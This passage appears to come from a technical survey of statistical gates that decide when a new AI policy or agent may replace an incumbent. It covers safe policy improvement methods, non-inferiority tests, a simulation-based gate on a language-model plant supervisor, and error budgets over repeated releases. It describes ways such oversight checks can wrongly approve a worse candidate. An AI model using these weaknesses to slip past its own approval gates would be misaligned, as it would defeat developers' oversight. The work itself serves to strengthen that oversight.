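| Importance weights alone | 77% | 1% |
| Doubly robust | 73% | 14% |

The 14% is well above the intended 5%. The guarantee holds only for large samples, and at N = 256 the weights are so uneven that the 3,973 questions have an effective sample size of about 25. Also at N = 256, the doubly robust intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

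With a better scoring program, larger values of N helped Qwen by up to 3.1 percentage points. The no-harm rule then gained only 0.4 points on average with importance weights alone, and 2.2 with the doubly robust estimate. The doubly robust estimate recovered most of the improvement, but it also let through too many harmful choices when the scoring program was weak. A developer could limit N to values for which the log still has a reasonable effective size, and forgo any gains from larger values.

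## Letting the candidate act only where the data support it

Most of the tests in the previous section accept or reject a whole policy. Other methods decide separately for each situation and keep the incumbent's action wherever there is too little evidence to support the candidate's.

### Comparing the two policies in the same environment

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, estimate a model of the environment from a log, with a bound on the model's error for each action in each state. (A state is a situation as the agent sees it.) These bounds define a set of possible environments that contains the true one with high probability. The method looks for the policy π that achieves

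max over π of min over ξ of [ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_b, ξ)]

where ξ is one possible environment, ρ is a policy's value in that environment, and π_b is the incumbent. Keeping the incumbent scores exactly zero, so the solution is never worse than the incumbent in any environment in the set.

Both policies inside the brackets run in the same environment. A cruder test compares the candidate's worst possible value with the incumbent's best possible value, which may come from two different environments. In one of Petrik and colleagues' examples, the candidate gains one point in a state that the model describes precisely, then copies the incumbent in an uncertain state worth either −10 or +10. The cruder test compares −9 with +10 and rejects the candidate, even though the candidate scores one point more than the incumbent whichever value the uncertain state has.

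The best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose there are two possible environments and two possible changes, and each change gains a point in a different environment and nothing in the other. Neither change guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with a coin toss gains half a point on average in either environment.

Petrik and colleagues proved that finding the exact solution is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a manageable time. For a single policy, finding the worst environment is easy because a program can work backwards and pick the worst outcome in each state separately. With two policies, an outcome that hurts the candidate may hurt the incumbent even more, so the outcomes in different states have to be chosen together. The proof uses Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Each variable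 becomes a state where the choice of environment sets the value to true or false, and the candidate's deficit reaches its maximum only if these values satisfy the formula.

The practical version of the method assumes that the model makes no errors about the incumbent's actions, which usually have the most records. This assumption makes the problem easy to solve. On a simulated website with 36 states, this version did best when data were scarce, whereas simply trusting the model could produce a policy much worse than the incumbent.

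Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, objected that the shortcut assumes the model has no errors when the incumbent occasionally tries every action, as some do. They proposed a simpler rule, SPIBB, based on counting.

### How SPIBB works

1. Count how often the log contains each action in each state, and use the observed frequencies as a model of the environment.
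2. Choose a threshold, N∧. Where an action has fewer records than this in a state, copy the incumbent's probability of taking it there.
3. Give the rest of the probability in that state to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.
4. Recalculate the values, because a change in one state affects the value of actions that lead to it. Repeat until the policy stops changing.

Suppose an agent gets two attempts to resolve each server alert, so the states are "first attempt" and "second attempt". It can restart the server, undo the latest update or move the work to another server. The log covers 1,000 alerts, 300 of which needed a second attempt, and the threshold is 100.

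| State | Action | Records | Fixed the problem | Incumbent's probability | SPIBB's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | Restart | 700 | 65% | 70% | 0% |
| First attempt | Undo update | 250 | 80% | 25% | 95% |
| First attempt | Move work | 50 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Second attempt | Restart | 180 | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Second attempt | Undo update | 90 | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Second attempt | Move work | 30 | 80% | 10% | 10% |

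On the first attempt, moving the work has too few records, so SPIBB keeps its probability at 5%. It gives the other 95% to undoing the update, which is better than restarting. On the second attempt, only restarting has enough records to reach the threshold. SPIBB therefore has no other well-recorded action to shift restarting's probability to, and the incumbent's behaviour stays the same.

The incumbent resolves 85% of alerts within two attempts, and the model predicts about 90% for the SPIBB policy. An ordinary learning algorithm would always move the work and predict 98%. But that prediction relies on 50 records for the first attempt and 30 for the second, and 24 successes in 30 records are compatible with a true rate from about 61% to 92%.

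Laroche and colleagues also tried a version that may reduce the probability of a rarely recorded action but never increase it. If moving the work had failed 45 times out of 50, this version could stop moving it. It has no safety guarantee, but it was even safer than the original in their experiments.

### What the guarantee is worth

With probability at least 1 − δ, the original version's policy π satisfies

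ρ(π, M\*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M\*) − ζ

where M\* is the true environment and ζ is the slack, the loss that the guarantee leaves possible. The slack is

ζ = [4V_max/(1 − γ)] × √[(2/N∧) × ln(2|X||A|2^|X|/δ)] − [ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂)]

V_max is the largest magnitude a policy's value can have. The discount γ sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. |X| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions, and M̂ is the model estimated from the log. The part before the minus sign is an error term, and the part after it is the improvement the model predicts, which reduces the slack.

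A small problem might have 10 states, 4 actions, a discount of 0.95, values of at most 1, a threshold of 1,000 and a 5% error limit. The logarithm is then ln(1,638,400), or about 14.3, and the square root is about 0.169. The factor in front of the square root is 4/0.05 = 80, so the error term is about 13.5.

Values in this problem range from −1 to 1, so no policy can be more than 2 worse than another. The predicted improvement is also at most 2, so the slack is at least 11.5. The guarantee therefore rules out nothing, even with 1,000 records supporting every action that the method changes.

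Reducing the error term even to 2 would take a threshold of about 46,000, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 73 million. These thresholds are so high mainly because of the factor of 80, which comes from allowing for errors that all point the same way and build up over many steps. The term 2^|X|, which covers every possible pattern of errors about which state comes next, matters less, since the error term would still be about 9.7 without it.

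SPIBB avoids one weakness of importance sampling. Laroche and colleagues point out that SPIBB's error term grows linearly with the number of steps that matter, whereas the data needed for importance sampling can grow exponentially.

### Why small thresholds can still work

In practice, researchers tune the threshold and use far smaller values. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) used thresholds of 3 to 7 on four test problems. One problem had 26 states and five actions, and its threshold of 7 gives an error term of about 220 at a 5% error limit.

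Even a small threshold on the number of records helps, because it stops the algorithm from choosing actions that did well by luck. Suppose the incumbent's usual action succeeds 80% of the time and three alternatives each succeed 60%. If the log has three records of each alternative, there is a 52% chance that at least one has a perfect score, and an ordinary learning algorithm would switch to it, lowering the success rate by 20 percentage points. With 20 records of each, the chance that any alternative has a logged success rate above 80% is below 5%. A threshold of 20 would therefore prevent most of these mistakes, although the proof requires far more data.

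Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a five-by-five grid and on randomly generated problems. They generated a new log and trained new policies 100,000 times, and measured both the average result and the average of the worst 1% of runs. SPIBB beat the existing methods on both measures. Two of those methods included their own safety tests, but their policies never passed, so a gate that used those tests would never have replaced the incumbent.

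*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) summarises a later benchmark in which SPIBB and a softer version of it were the most reliable methods. One rival method, which lowers the scores of rarely tried actions, matched their average performance.

These experiments can't give the probability of a false approval on a new task. A gate that uses SPIBB with a small threshold should still test the resulting policy on data the method has not used.

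### Small changes on thin evidence

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt. An action with 99 records gets no extra probability, and one with 100 can take over completely. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with a limit on the total change in each state:

Σ over actions of e(x, a) × |π(a|x) − π_b(a|x)| ≤ ε

Here e(x, a) measures the uncertainty about action a in state x. It shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so a change to an action with many records uses up less of the limit.

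In the server example, SPIBB changed nothing on the second attempt. With a 5% error limit and ε = 0.1, the soft version would shift nearly 12 percentage points of probability from restarting to moving the work. The estimated success rate of second attempts would rise from 50% to about 55%.

If the model predicts that a policy will do at least as well as the incumbent in every state, one of the soft version's guarantees limits the policy's loss to εV_max/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.1 and a discount of 0.95, this is twice V_max, so the bound is again useless. Reducing it to 5% of V_max would require ε = 0.0025, which would allow a shift of only 0.3 points in the example. A more general guarantee worsens with the cube of the number of steps that matter. Nadjahi and colleagues nevertheless found that the soft version beat SPIBB, which has the tighter theoretical bound, on both average performance and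 safety.

Like importance sampling, both versions need the incumbent's probabilities. Simão and colleagues estimate each one as the share of visits to a state in which the incumbent took the action. This adds to the slack

[2R_max/(1 − γ)] × √[(3|X||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′))/(2N)]

where R_max is the largest reward in one step, N is the number of logged episodes, and the chance of error rises by 2δ′. In the problem with 10 states and 4 actions, 10,000 episodes would add about 0.17 if δ′ is 1% and rewards are scaled so that values stay within 1. This is small beside 13.5, and their experiments also showed little loss from using an estimated incumbent.

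### When situations rarely repeat

Counting works only if situations recur. A language-model agent almost never sees exactly the same conversation twice, so nearly every count would be zero or one. Laroche and colleagues' version for neural networks uses pseudo-counts, which estimate how familiar a situation is. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) consider this approach impractical for large problems.

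Their method limits how much each update can change the policy. It applies while the agent is still acting and gathering data, so the incumbent is simply the current version. The agent also learns a world model, which predicts rewards and what happens next. If no action's probability grows by a factor of 1/γ or more, the slack is at most

ζ = T × (L_R/γ + K × L_P) × [1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ)]

T is the average episode length, and L_R and L_P are the model's average errors in predicting rewards and next states. K converts errors about states into errors about value, and D is the largest factor by which any action's probability grows. The developer can estimate L_R and L_P from the current version's data without counting visits to each state.

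This guarantee also requires small updates and a very accurate model. With a discount of 0.95, an action that the incumbent takes 20% of the time can rise to only about 21% in one update. Suppose episodes last 50 steps, no probability grows by more than 3%, and the model predicts next states perfectly but is off by 0.001 on the average reward. The slack is still about 3.6, while the largest possible loss is 2 if values run from −1 to 1.

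Like PPO, a widely used learning method, the practical algorithm removes the incentive to move further from the current version but doesn't strictly enforce the limit. It scored higher overall than PPO on 57 Atari games with added randomness.

Delgrange and colleagues also show how an agent can lose reward by treating two different situations as one. In a small maze, chance determines which of two corridors the agent enters. At the end, moving up earns a large reward in one corridor and a heavy penalty in the other. PPO learned to represent the two end squares as the same place, so it always took the safe option and earned about 4.8. Deep SPI learned to tell them apart and earned about 8. Any gate that decides situation by situation depends on such distinctions, because evidence from one situation may not hold in another that looks similar.

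### When the incumbent itself is unsafe

SPIBB copies the incumbent wherever data are scarce, including its dangerous actions. Galesloot and colleagues therefore combine SPIBB with a *shield*, a filter that removes risky actions before SPIBB chooses from the rest.

The developer lists the states to avoid and the states to reach, and must know which transitions between states are possible. The program uses the log to compute an interval for the probability of each transition. For each action, it then finds the highest risk of failure that these intervals allow, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. If an action's risk exceeds a limit, the shield removes it from both the incumbent's and the candidate's behaviour.

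The intervals can be wide. With 800 possible transitions and a total error limit of 10%, an action with 100 records has intervals that extend 22 percentage points either side of its estimates. If the action could lead to an unsafe state, it would fail a 20% risk limit even if it had never led to one in the log. Meeting a 1% limit, which Galesloot and colleagues set for their largest problem, would take more than 48,000 records per action at the same error level.

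If no action in a state meets the limit, the shield keeps the one that comes closest, along with any that are nearly as good. With small logs, it may therefore mostly rank actions by risk, without providing the guarantee. The ranking still seems to help. In a Pacman-like maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 10 of 1,000 runs with the shield did better than the average run without it. On the other three problems, the shield also helped most when data were scarce.

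### Capping how far the candidate departs

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, hold risk at a level that the user chooses. They limit each action's probability to at most β times the incumbent's, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one:

π^(β)(a|x) ∝ min[π(a|x), β × π₀(a|x)]

where π is the candidate and π₀ is the incumbent. A low cap gives the incumbent's policy and a high one gives the candidate's.

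The incumbent in the earlier example restarts the server 80% of the time and undoes the update 20% of the time. Suppose a candidate restarts the server 40% of the time and undoes the update 60% of the time. Suppose also that 8 of 800 logged restarts and 16 of 200 logged undone updates caused an outage, and that the company accepts outages in at most 5% of cases.

| Cap β | Restart | Undo update | Estimated outage risk |
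|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 5.5% |

The risk estimate reweights the log as in importance sampling. It also adds one imaginary record with the worst possible outcome and the largest possible weight. The program starts with the lowest cap and raises it until the estimate would exceed 5%. It stops at a cap of about 2.3, where the policy undoes the update 54% of the time.

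Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected risk is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × s

where α is the chosen limit, B is the largest possible loss, and s measures how much the cap would change, in relative terms, if one record were different. The proof assumes that the incumbent already meets the limit, that the mix of situations stays the same and that the developer knows both policies' probabilities. In practice the method also approximates some of the weights.

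The guarantee holds on average over many logs and situations, so a particular log can still lead to a policy that exceeds the limit. The method also doesn't test whether the candidate performs better than the incumbent.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in simulated molecule design. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the constraints. The cap controlled this rate. Fairly loose caps, above 60%, also led to slightly better designs because the model wasted fewer attempts.

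### A language model supervising a distillation column

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested a gate that checks each decision by simulation. The plant was a simulated column that separates two liquids, and the aim was to keep both products at their target purity. Rosenthal compared four arrangements:

- PID, a standard feedback controller, with fixed targets
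- model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the plant to plan ahead, also with fixed targets
- MPC with a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, proposing new purity targets every five minutes
- the same agent and MPC, with a gate between them

The gate copied the state of the simulated plant and ran the copy forward for 30 minutes under the proposed targets. It checked nine constraints on purity, liquid levels, flows and equipment limits. If the copy broke any of them, the gate blocked the proposal and used the last target it had accepted.

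Without the gate, the agent did better than MPC when the plant started away from its normal conditions and had to reach the target, with a 95th-percentile error of 59 against 162 for MPC. But about 416 of the agent's 800 runs of this kind collapsed, so the lower error doesn't make it dependable there. The agent did far worse than MPC when the plant was already on target and had to stay there through a disturbance, with an error of 3.90 against 0.38.

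Rosenthal then tested the gate on disturbances. When the feed fell by 20% in normal conditions, the error was 0.30 for PID and 0.02 for MPC. The table gives the agent's median errors in that test and at two operating points where it often failed.

| Test | Agent without gate | Agent with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions, feed falls 20% | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| First trouble spot, feed rises 20% | 6.40 | 0.49 |
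| Second trouble spot, feed rises 20% | 2.41 | 0.51 |

The gate improved results in normal conditions by blocking 11 of every 12 of the agent's proposals and keeping the original target.

At the trouble spots, the agent sometimes treated the disturbed purity as its new target and kept following it as it drifted. The gate cut the 95th-percentile error at the first spot from 11.5 to 0.77 but didn't bring the plant back to its original target. Each early proposal looked safe for the next 30 minutes, so the gate accepted it. By the time the gate blocked a proposal, its fallback target had drifted too. Adding one clarifying instruction to the agent's prompt worked better. At the first trouble spot, without any gate, the instruction reduced the runs with this failure from six in ten to none and the median error to 0.13.

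The gate also blocked harmless proposals. Of its 590 blocks, 534 occurred because the purity target was exactly at a safety limit, so a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. In 318 of the 590 cases, the gate replaced a proposal that had moved away from the original target. In another 221, it blocked the original target and then substituted the same target. The other 51 blocks ended the run at the first proposal because the gate had no earlier target to use instead. These included all 50 runs at one operating point, where the agent had behaved well without a gate. Setting the target slightly inside the limit would probably prevent most of these blocks, but Rosenthal did not test this.

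The gate's forecasts came from an exact copy of the simulated plant. A model of a real plant would have errors, so the gate would need wider safety limits. Rosenthal suggests leaving MPC in charge by default and using the agent only when the plant is far from normal conditions, with the gate checking every proposal. Nobody has tested that arrangement on this benchmark. The agent had many collapsed runs far from normal conditions, which is a reason to test the arrangement before relying on it.

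## How non-inferiority tests and safe policy improvement guarantees compare

A developer may test a candidate on fresh tasks and also compute a safe policy improvement guarantee for it from a log. Both results bound how far the candidate can fall below the incumbent, so the oversight layer can compare them once they are in the same notation.

### One notation for both

Let Δ be the candidate's value minus the incumbent's, and let α be the error limit, such as 5%. A lower confidence bound L satisfies

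Pr(L ≤ Δ) ≥ 1 − α

A non-inferiority gate approves the candidate if L > −M, where M is the margin. A safe policy improvement method returns a policy that satisfies

Pr(Δ ≥ −ζ) ≥ 1 − α

where ζ is the slack. The translation between the two is original reasoning, but it needs only these definitions.

Suppose a gate returns the candidate if it passes the non-inferiority test and the incumbent otherwise. Returning the incumbent loses nothing. A candidate that is worse by M or more passes only if L is above Δ, which happens with probability at most α. The returned policy therefore loses less than M with probability at least 1 − α, which is a safe policy improvement guarantee with slack M. Conversely, a guarantee with slack ζ makes −ζ a lower confidence bound on Δ, so the candidate passes a non-inferiority test with any margin larger than ζ.

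With zero slack, the guarantee becomes a claim of no loss, which differs from superiority only in that a tie also satisfies it. Sawarni and colleagues use a gate that requires a lower bound above zero, which is an ordinary superiority test. A method can also reach zero slack by keeping the incumbent policy, as Simão and colleagues note SPIBB does at its strictest setting.

The test has the same form whatever is being compared. *Multiple testing* (2026) uses the same hypotheses for a new drug and a new policy, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) uses them for prediction models. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) calls passing the test a decision with controlled error, under the method's assumptions. Passing doesn't prove that the loss is within the margin. Thomas and colleagues likewise write that calling a policy safe describes what the data justify believing about it, rather than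 a fact about the policy itself.

### A margin is a judgement and a slack is a calculation

People choose a non-inferiority margin based on how much a loss would matter. The slack in SPIBB's bound instead comes from a formula whose inputs, including the record threshold, the number of states and the error limit, don't depend on how serious a failure would be.

A gate that uses the computed slack ζ as its margin passes every candidate, because it compares −ζ with itself. Less data gives a larger slack, so a developer who tests less gets a looser margin. The noise-based margin that Hou and colleagues used has a similar fault, although a candidate could still fail their test.

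*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment showing that a computed slack may protect little of the incumbent's advantage. In the simulation, a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall, but has to start again if it goes over. The incumbent scored 29.5 and a random policy scored 20.7. For one method, the researchers accepted a slack of 8 points, so the guaranteed floor was 21.5. If the random policy is treated as the null policy, the incumbent's advantage is 8.8 points, and a loss of 8 would leave only 9% of it. A drug regulator might require a margin that preserves half the advantage, which would be 4.4 points here.

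The policies performed much better than guaranteed. Even the worst 1% of runs averaged 29.6 or more. A large slack is therefore weak evidence about a candidate and doesn't show that it is bad. A test on fresh tasks might show whether it is.

Laroche and colleagues come close to treating the slack computed from their bound as a judgement about how much loss is acceptable. In one benchmark, where the incumbent was already near-optimal, they remark that a loss of half the gap between the incumbent and the best possible policy is still a good performance, and that their theory predicts such a loss. But with 50 states, four actions and a threshold of 10 records, the error term in their bound is about 236 at a 5% error limit. No policy in the benchmark can score above 1, so the bound would have allowed any loss. A better defence is that the loss is only about 6% of the incumbent's advantage over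 a random policy, given how they built the benchmark.

The oversight layer should choose M first and then calculate how much data a slack of that size requires. For a slack of 8 points in the boat problem, Scholl and colleagues calculate that SPIBB needs about 1.8 million records of an action in a state before it may change that action's probability there. They left SPIBB out of the experiment because it would only have copied the incumbent. The number of records required is proportional to the inverse square of the slack, so a slack of 4.4 points would require about 6 million.

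Some methods let the developer set the slack directly. Scholl and colleagues' corrected version of soft SPIBB limits how far the policy may move, which fixes the slack before anyone sees the data. After a million steps, halving the slack from 8 to 4 reduced the average of the worst 1% of runs from 32.1 to 30.9, so the tighter guarantee came with less improvement.

### What poor data does to each

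The two approaches usually fail in opposite directions. This comparison is also original reasoning. A lower bound is an estimate of the difference minus an allowance for error. If the log covers the candidate's actions poorly, either the allowance grows or the estimate falls, and SPIBB goes back to the incumbent's behaviour. This usually delays the deployment of a good candidate.

Poor assay sensitivity shrinks the estimated difference. If an evaluation shows only a fraction c of the true difference, then with enough tasks a gate with margin M will approve almost any candidate whose true loss is below M/c. When the incumbent rescues 80% of the candidate's episodes at random, c is 0.2, and a five-point margin is effectively a 25-point margin. Running more tasks then makes the gate more likely to approve a candidate whose true loss is between five and 25 points.

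The contrast comes mostly from the margin, and much less from whether the data are fresh or logged. If M is zero, M/c is also zero. Dilution then shrinks a loss without removing it, which makes a better candidate harder to approve but doesn't help a worse one. A safe policy improvement gate with positive slack has the same weakness as a non-inferiority test. Suppose engineers repaired 80% of all failures before the log recorded the outcome. A candidate that is really 20 points worse would look four points worse, and a gate with a slack of five points could approve it even if the log had perfect coverage.

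A guarantee can also fail because its proof assumes something false. Soft SPIBB, the version by Nadjahi and colleagues that allows small changes on thin evidence, came with a general guarantee whose proof assumed that uncertainty about the environment grows, on average, by less than a factor of 1/γ from one step to the next, where γ is the discount factor. Scholl and colleagues found a simple counterexample in which one action leads to two final states equally often. A hundred records of the action leave about 50 for each final state. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of records, it is about 1.41 times as large at the final states, but with a discount factor of 0.95 the assumption allows growth only up to about 1.05 times. In a standard benchmark of random problems, they found no case with a discount factor above 0.6 where the assumption held throughout. By then,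 two later works had repeated the claim that the method was provably safe.

After corrections, a narrower guarantee still holds for policies that look at least as good as the incumbent in every state. The loss of the general proof is only weak evidence about how well the method works, and the best performer from the SPIBB family in Scholl and colleagues' experiments was another version without a general proof. But the original guarantee shouldn't count as evidence when deciding whether to let a policy override the incumbent, and more data wouldn't repair it.

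Both approaches also fail if the score leaves out a harm, such as deleted databases. Galesloot and colleagues point out that SPIBB's guarantee puts no separate limit on unsafe outcomes.

### One data set, three gates

The type of bound can decide the result even when the data are sound. Suppose both agents attempt the same 1,000 tasks, and the score differences lie between −1 and 1, with a mean of 0.01 in the candidate's favour and a standard deviation of 0.3. With pass-or-fail scoring, this would happen if the candidate alone completed 50 tasks and the incumbent alone completed 40. At a 5% error limit, the usual approximation gives

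L = 0.01 − 1.645 × 0.3/√1,000 = −0.006

and Hoeffding's inequality gives

L = 0.01 − 2 × √[ln(1/0.05)/(2 × 1,000)] = −0.067

The last column of the table shows how many pairs each gate would need to approve a candidate with the same mean and standard deviation.

| Gate | Lower bound | Must be above | Decision | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-inferiority, usual approximation | −0.006 | −0.02 | approve | 270 |
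| Superiority, usual approximation | −0.006 | 0 | keep the incumbent | 2,440 |
| Non-inferiority, Hoeffding's inequality | −0.067 | −0.02 | keep the incumbent | 6,700 |

The non-inferiority gate's approval assumes that the tasks are independent and representative, that the average of 1,000 differences is roughly normally distributed, and that a two-point loss is tolerable. The superiority gate makes the same statistical assumptions but doesn't require anyone to judge what loss is tolerable. If the superiority gate rejects the agent, this shows only that the data can't rule out a small loss.

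Hoeffding's inequality drops the normality assumption and needs only independent tasks and a known range. But it ignores the observed standard deviation of 0.3 and allows for the largest possible one, 1. The candidate would fail a superiority test with this bound too, and would need about 60,000 pairs to pass one. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound uses the observed spread and still holds for any distribution within the range. Here the lower bound is −0.033, and the candidate would need about 1,700 pairs to pass with the two-point margin.

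The usual approximation is reasonable for these data. Any outcome that affects more than 0.3% of tasks would probably appear at least once in a sample of 1,000, so a total failure that the sample missed could lower the average by only about 0.003, which is small compared with a margin of 0.02.

Tests are much less reliable on weighted logs. In the earlier example of ten-step episodes, one pattern made up 5.6% of the candidate's episodes but only one in 1,024 of the incumbent's. A log of 1,000 incumbent episodes would miss that pattern about 38% of the time. If those episodes are successes, missing them makes the candidate look worse and probably keeps the incumbent in place, but if the score counts damage, missing them hides the damage. Chandak and colleagues avoid the standard t-test on such data because extreme weights and unequal variances can badly violate its assumptions.

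An approximate bound can still be far more useful than a proven one. In the boat problem, Scholl and colleagues also tried DUIPI, which estimates its own uncertainty by assuming normal distributions and ignoring some correlations. After 500,000 steps, its lower bound was 37.2 and its worst 1% of runs averaged 37.7. The provably safe method had a bound of 21.5, and its worst 1% averaged 31.4, or 33.7 with the empirical Bernstein bound. The DUIPI bound held in every run, but it isn't guaranteed to hold on another problem.

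A finite-sample bound also does not protect against a change in the tasks. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) studied gates that let a decision model act alone when its confidence is above a threshold, chosen to keep its accuracy at a promised level. Thresholds chosen from the observed accuracy alone failed to keep that level in 147 of 190 evaluations, while those chosen by a finite-sample method called Learn then Test never failed. All of those evaluations drew the calibration and test data from the same source. When Brom and Weigang set a threshold using English requests to Jev and applied it to 51 other combinations of language and region, the promised 95% accuracy held in only eight. Thomas and colleagues similarly suggest that, if the environment is changing, wrongly assuming a normal distribution may be a smaller problem than the change itself.

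### Fresh trials, logs and individual states

In a trial on fresh tasks, the developer can assign tasks to agents at random or give both agents the same tasks. The developer has no such control over the data in a log, so using it depends on the assumptions described earlier about action probabilities and unrecorded information.

The source of the data and the form of the claim are separate choices. *Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) is a reinforcement learning method that runs the current policy and the new one in ten fresh trials each and compares them with a t-test. With so few runs, the test could detect only large improvements, since the new policy would need a lead of about 0.8 standard deviations to pass at a one-sided 5% error limit. A developer could also compute a lower bound from a log and compare it with a margin that people have judged acceptable. That would combine the reinforcement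 learning data with the regulators' reasoning about losses.

The claims can also differ in scope. A non-inferiority test usually concerns one average. With a five-point margin, a candidate could lose almost 25 points on a fifth of the tasks and still be non-inferior if it matched the incumbent on the rest. Scholl and colleagues give SPIBB's bound for every state, so a slack of five points would rule out a loss that large from any state where those tasks begin.

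This stronger claim covers only the states that the model distinguishes. It also requires many records for each action that the method changes, which is one reason the computed slack is so large.

The table compares the tools for a single decision. All of them also assume that future tasks will resemble the ones in the data.

| Tool | Needs | Guarantees, up to the error limit | Leaves unchecked |
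|---|---|---|---|
| Non-inferiority test on fresh tasks | representative tasks and a justified margin | average loss below M | whether the evaluation could show a loss, and losses in particular situations |
| Superiority test on fresh tasks | representative tasks, and usually more of them | a higher average score | scoring that favours the candidate, and losses in particular situations |
| Importance sampling with a finite-sample bound | known action probabilities, bounded scores, and enough coverage to approve anything | value at or above a chosen floor | whether the floor matches the incumbent's true value |
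| SPIBB | states that recur, and many records of each changed action | loss of at most ζ | whether ζ is tolerable, and whether the incumbent is safe |

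## Controlling false approvals over a long series of candidates

The tests described so far compare one candidate with one incumbent. A developer who trains a new version every week will run such a test many times. Even if each test has at most a 5% chance of a false approval, the chance of at least one over the series can be far higher.

### Why a sound test fails when repeated

The earlier example of 20 unacceptable policies, at least one of which would pass 64% of the time, applies equally to candidates that arrive one after another. If k candidates fall exactly at the limit of the standard and every test uses independent data, the chance of at least one false approval is

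1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

This reaches 99.4% after 100 candidates. With the 2.5% limit used in the non-inferiority examples, it is 40% after 20.

Reusing the same test set adds a separate problem, because later candidates come to depend on it. If eight candidates each have a true success rate of 90% and a developer keeps the one that scores best on 100 tasks, the winner's score will be about four points too high on average, by luck alone (less if the candidates fail on the same tasks). The developer then builds the next candidates from that winner, so they inherit whatever happened to suit those 100 tasks. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual corrections for the number of tests don't fix this, because they assume that a candidate doesn't depend on the data used to test it.

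Stopping when the result looks good causes a third problem, even with one candidate and new tasks. If a developer plans 800 tasks but runs a test at the 2.5% level after every 80 and stops at the first pass, the chance of a false approval rises to about 10%. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes that this chance approaches 100% if the checking continues indefinitely. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey with no real effect and checked the results after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary p-values gave far too many false positives, while a test designed for repeated checking kept the false positive rate below 5%.

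### Fresh data for a frozen candidate

The most direct remedy for a reused test set is to stop changing the candidate and then collect new data. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set out a procedure for this, which they revised in 2026:

1. The developer creates and compares candidates on development data, without restrictions.
2. The developer picks one candidate and freezes it, along with the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
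3. The gate records the error level for this attempt before anyone sees a result.
4. Both agents attempt newly drawn tasks, and the gate decides. The attempt counts even if the candidate fails or the test breaks off.

ZayxShawn (2026) objects in *PACE* that a self-improving agent rarely has a steady supply of new tasks with known answers. Random draws from a large pool can partly replace that supply. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and tested two successive candidates. After freezing each candidate, they tested it on 25,000 random draws from the same pool of 49,968 images. The gate approved the first, which gained 11.9 percentage points, and refused the second, which scored 0.02 points lower than its predecessor. Those conclusions hold for accuracy on the pool, which may differ from accuracy on new images.

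### Dividing an error budget over an unlimited series

False approvals can accumulate even when each test uses fresh data. To limit them, the gate can use an *error budget*, which is the total probability of false approval allowed over the whole series, split across the tests. The chance of at least one false approval is at most the sum of the chances for each test, so if the shares α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on add up to at most 5%, the chance of any false approval is also at most 5%. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) calls this method alpha-spending and notes that it works however the tests depend on one another.

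An endless series of shares can have a finite sum if the shares shrink. The table shows three ways to divide a 5% budget. The figures in brackets are the number of tasks needed per agent in the earlier example, where both agents complete 90% of tasks, the margin is five points and the power is 90%.

| Share for test k | Test 1 | Test 10 | Test 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%/50, for at most 50 tests | 0.1% (1,380) | 0.1% (1,380) | 0.1% (1,380) |
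| 5%/[k(k + 1)] | 2.5% (757) | 0.045% (1,520) | 0.002% (2,100) |
| 5%/2ᵏ | 2.5% (757) | 0.005% (1,930) | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵% (6,600) |

A developer who knows the number of tests in advance can split the 5% allowed chance of a false approval evenly among them. Otherwise, giving the kth test a share of 5%/[k(k + 1)] is a reasonable choice, since the fiftieth test then needs less than three times as many tasks as the first. If the share is halved each time, later tests soon need a very large number of tasks.

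Screening out weak candidates on development data first saves error budget, because only candidates that reach the formal test use it. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019) presents ADDIS-Spending, a more complicated rule that saves budget by moving on to a smaller share only when a p-value is neither very high nor very low, but every share is smaller to begin with. Its standard guarantee requires independent p-values, and *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) shows that the method is not valid for drug trials that test several treatments in several stages.

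### Testing by betting

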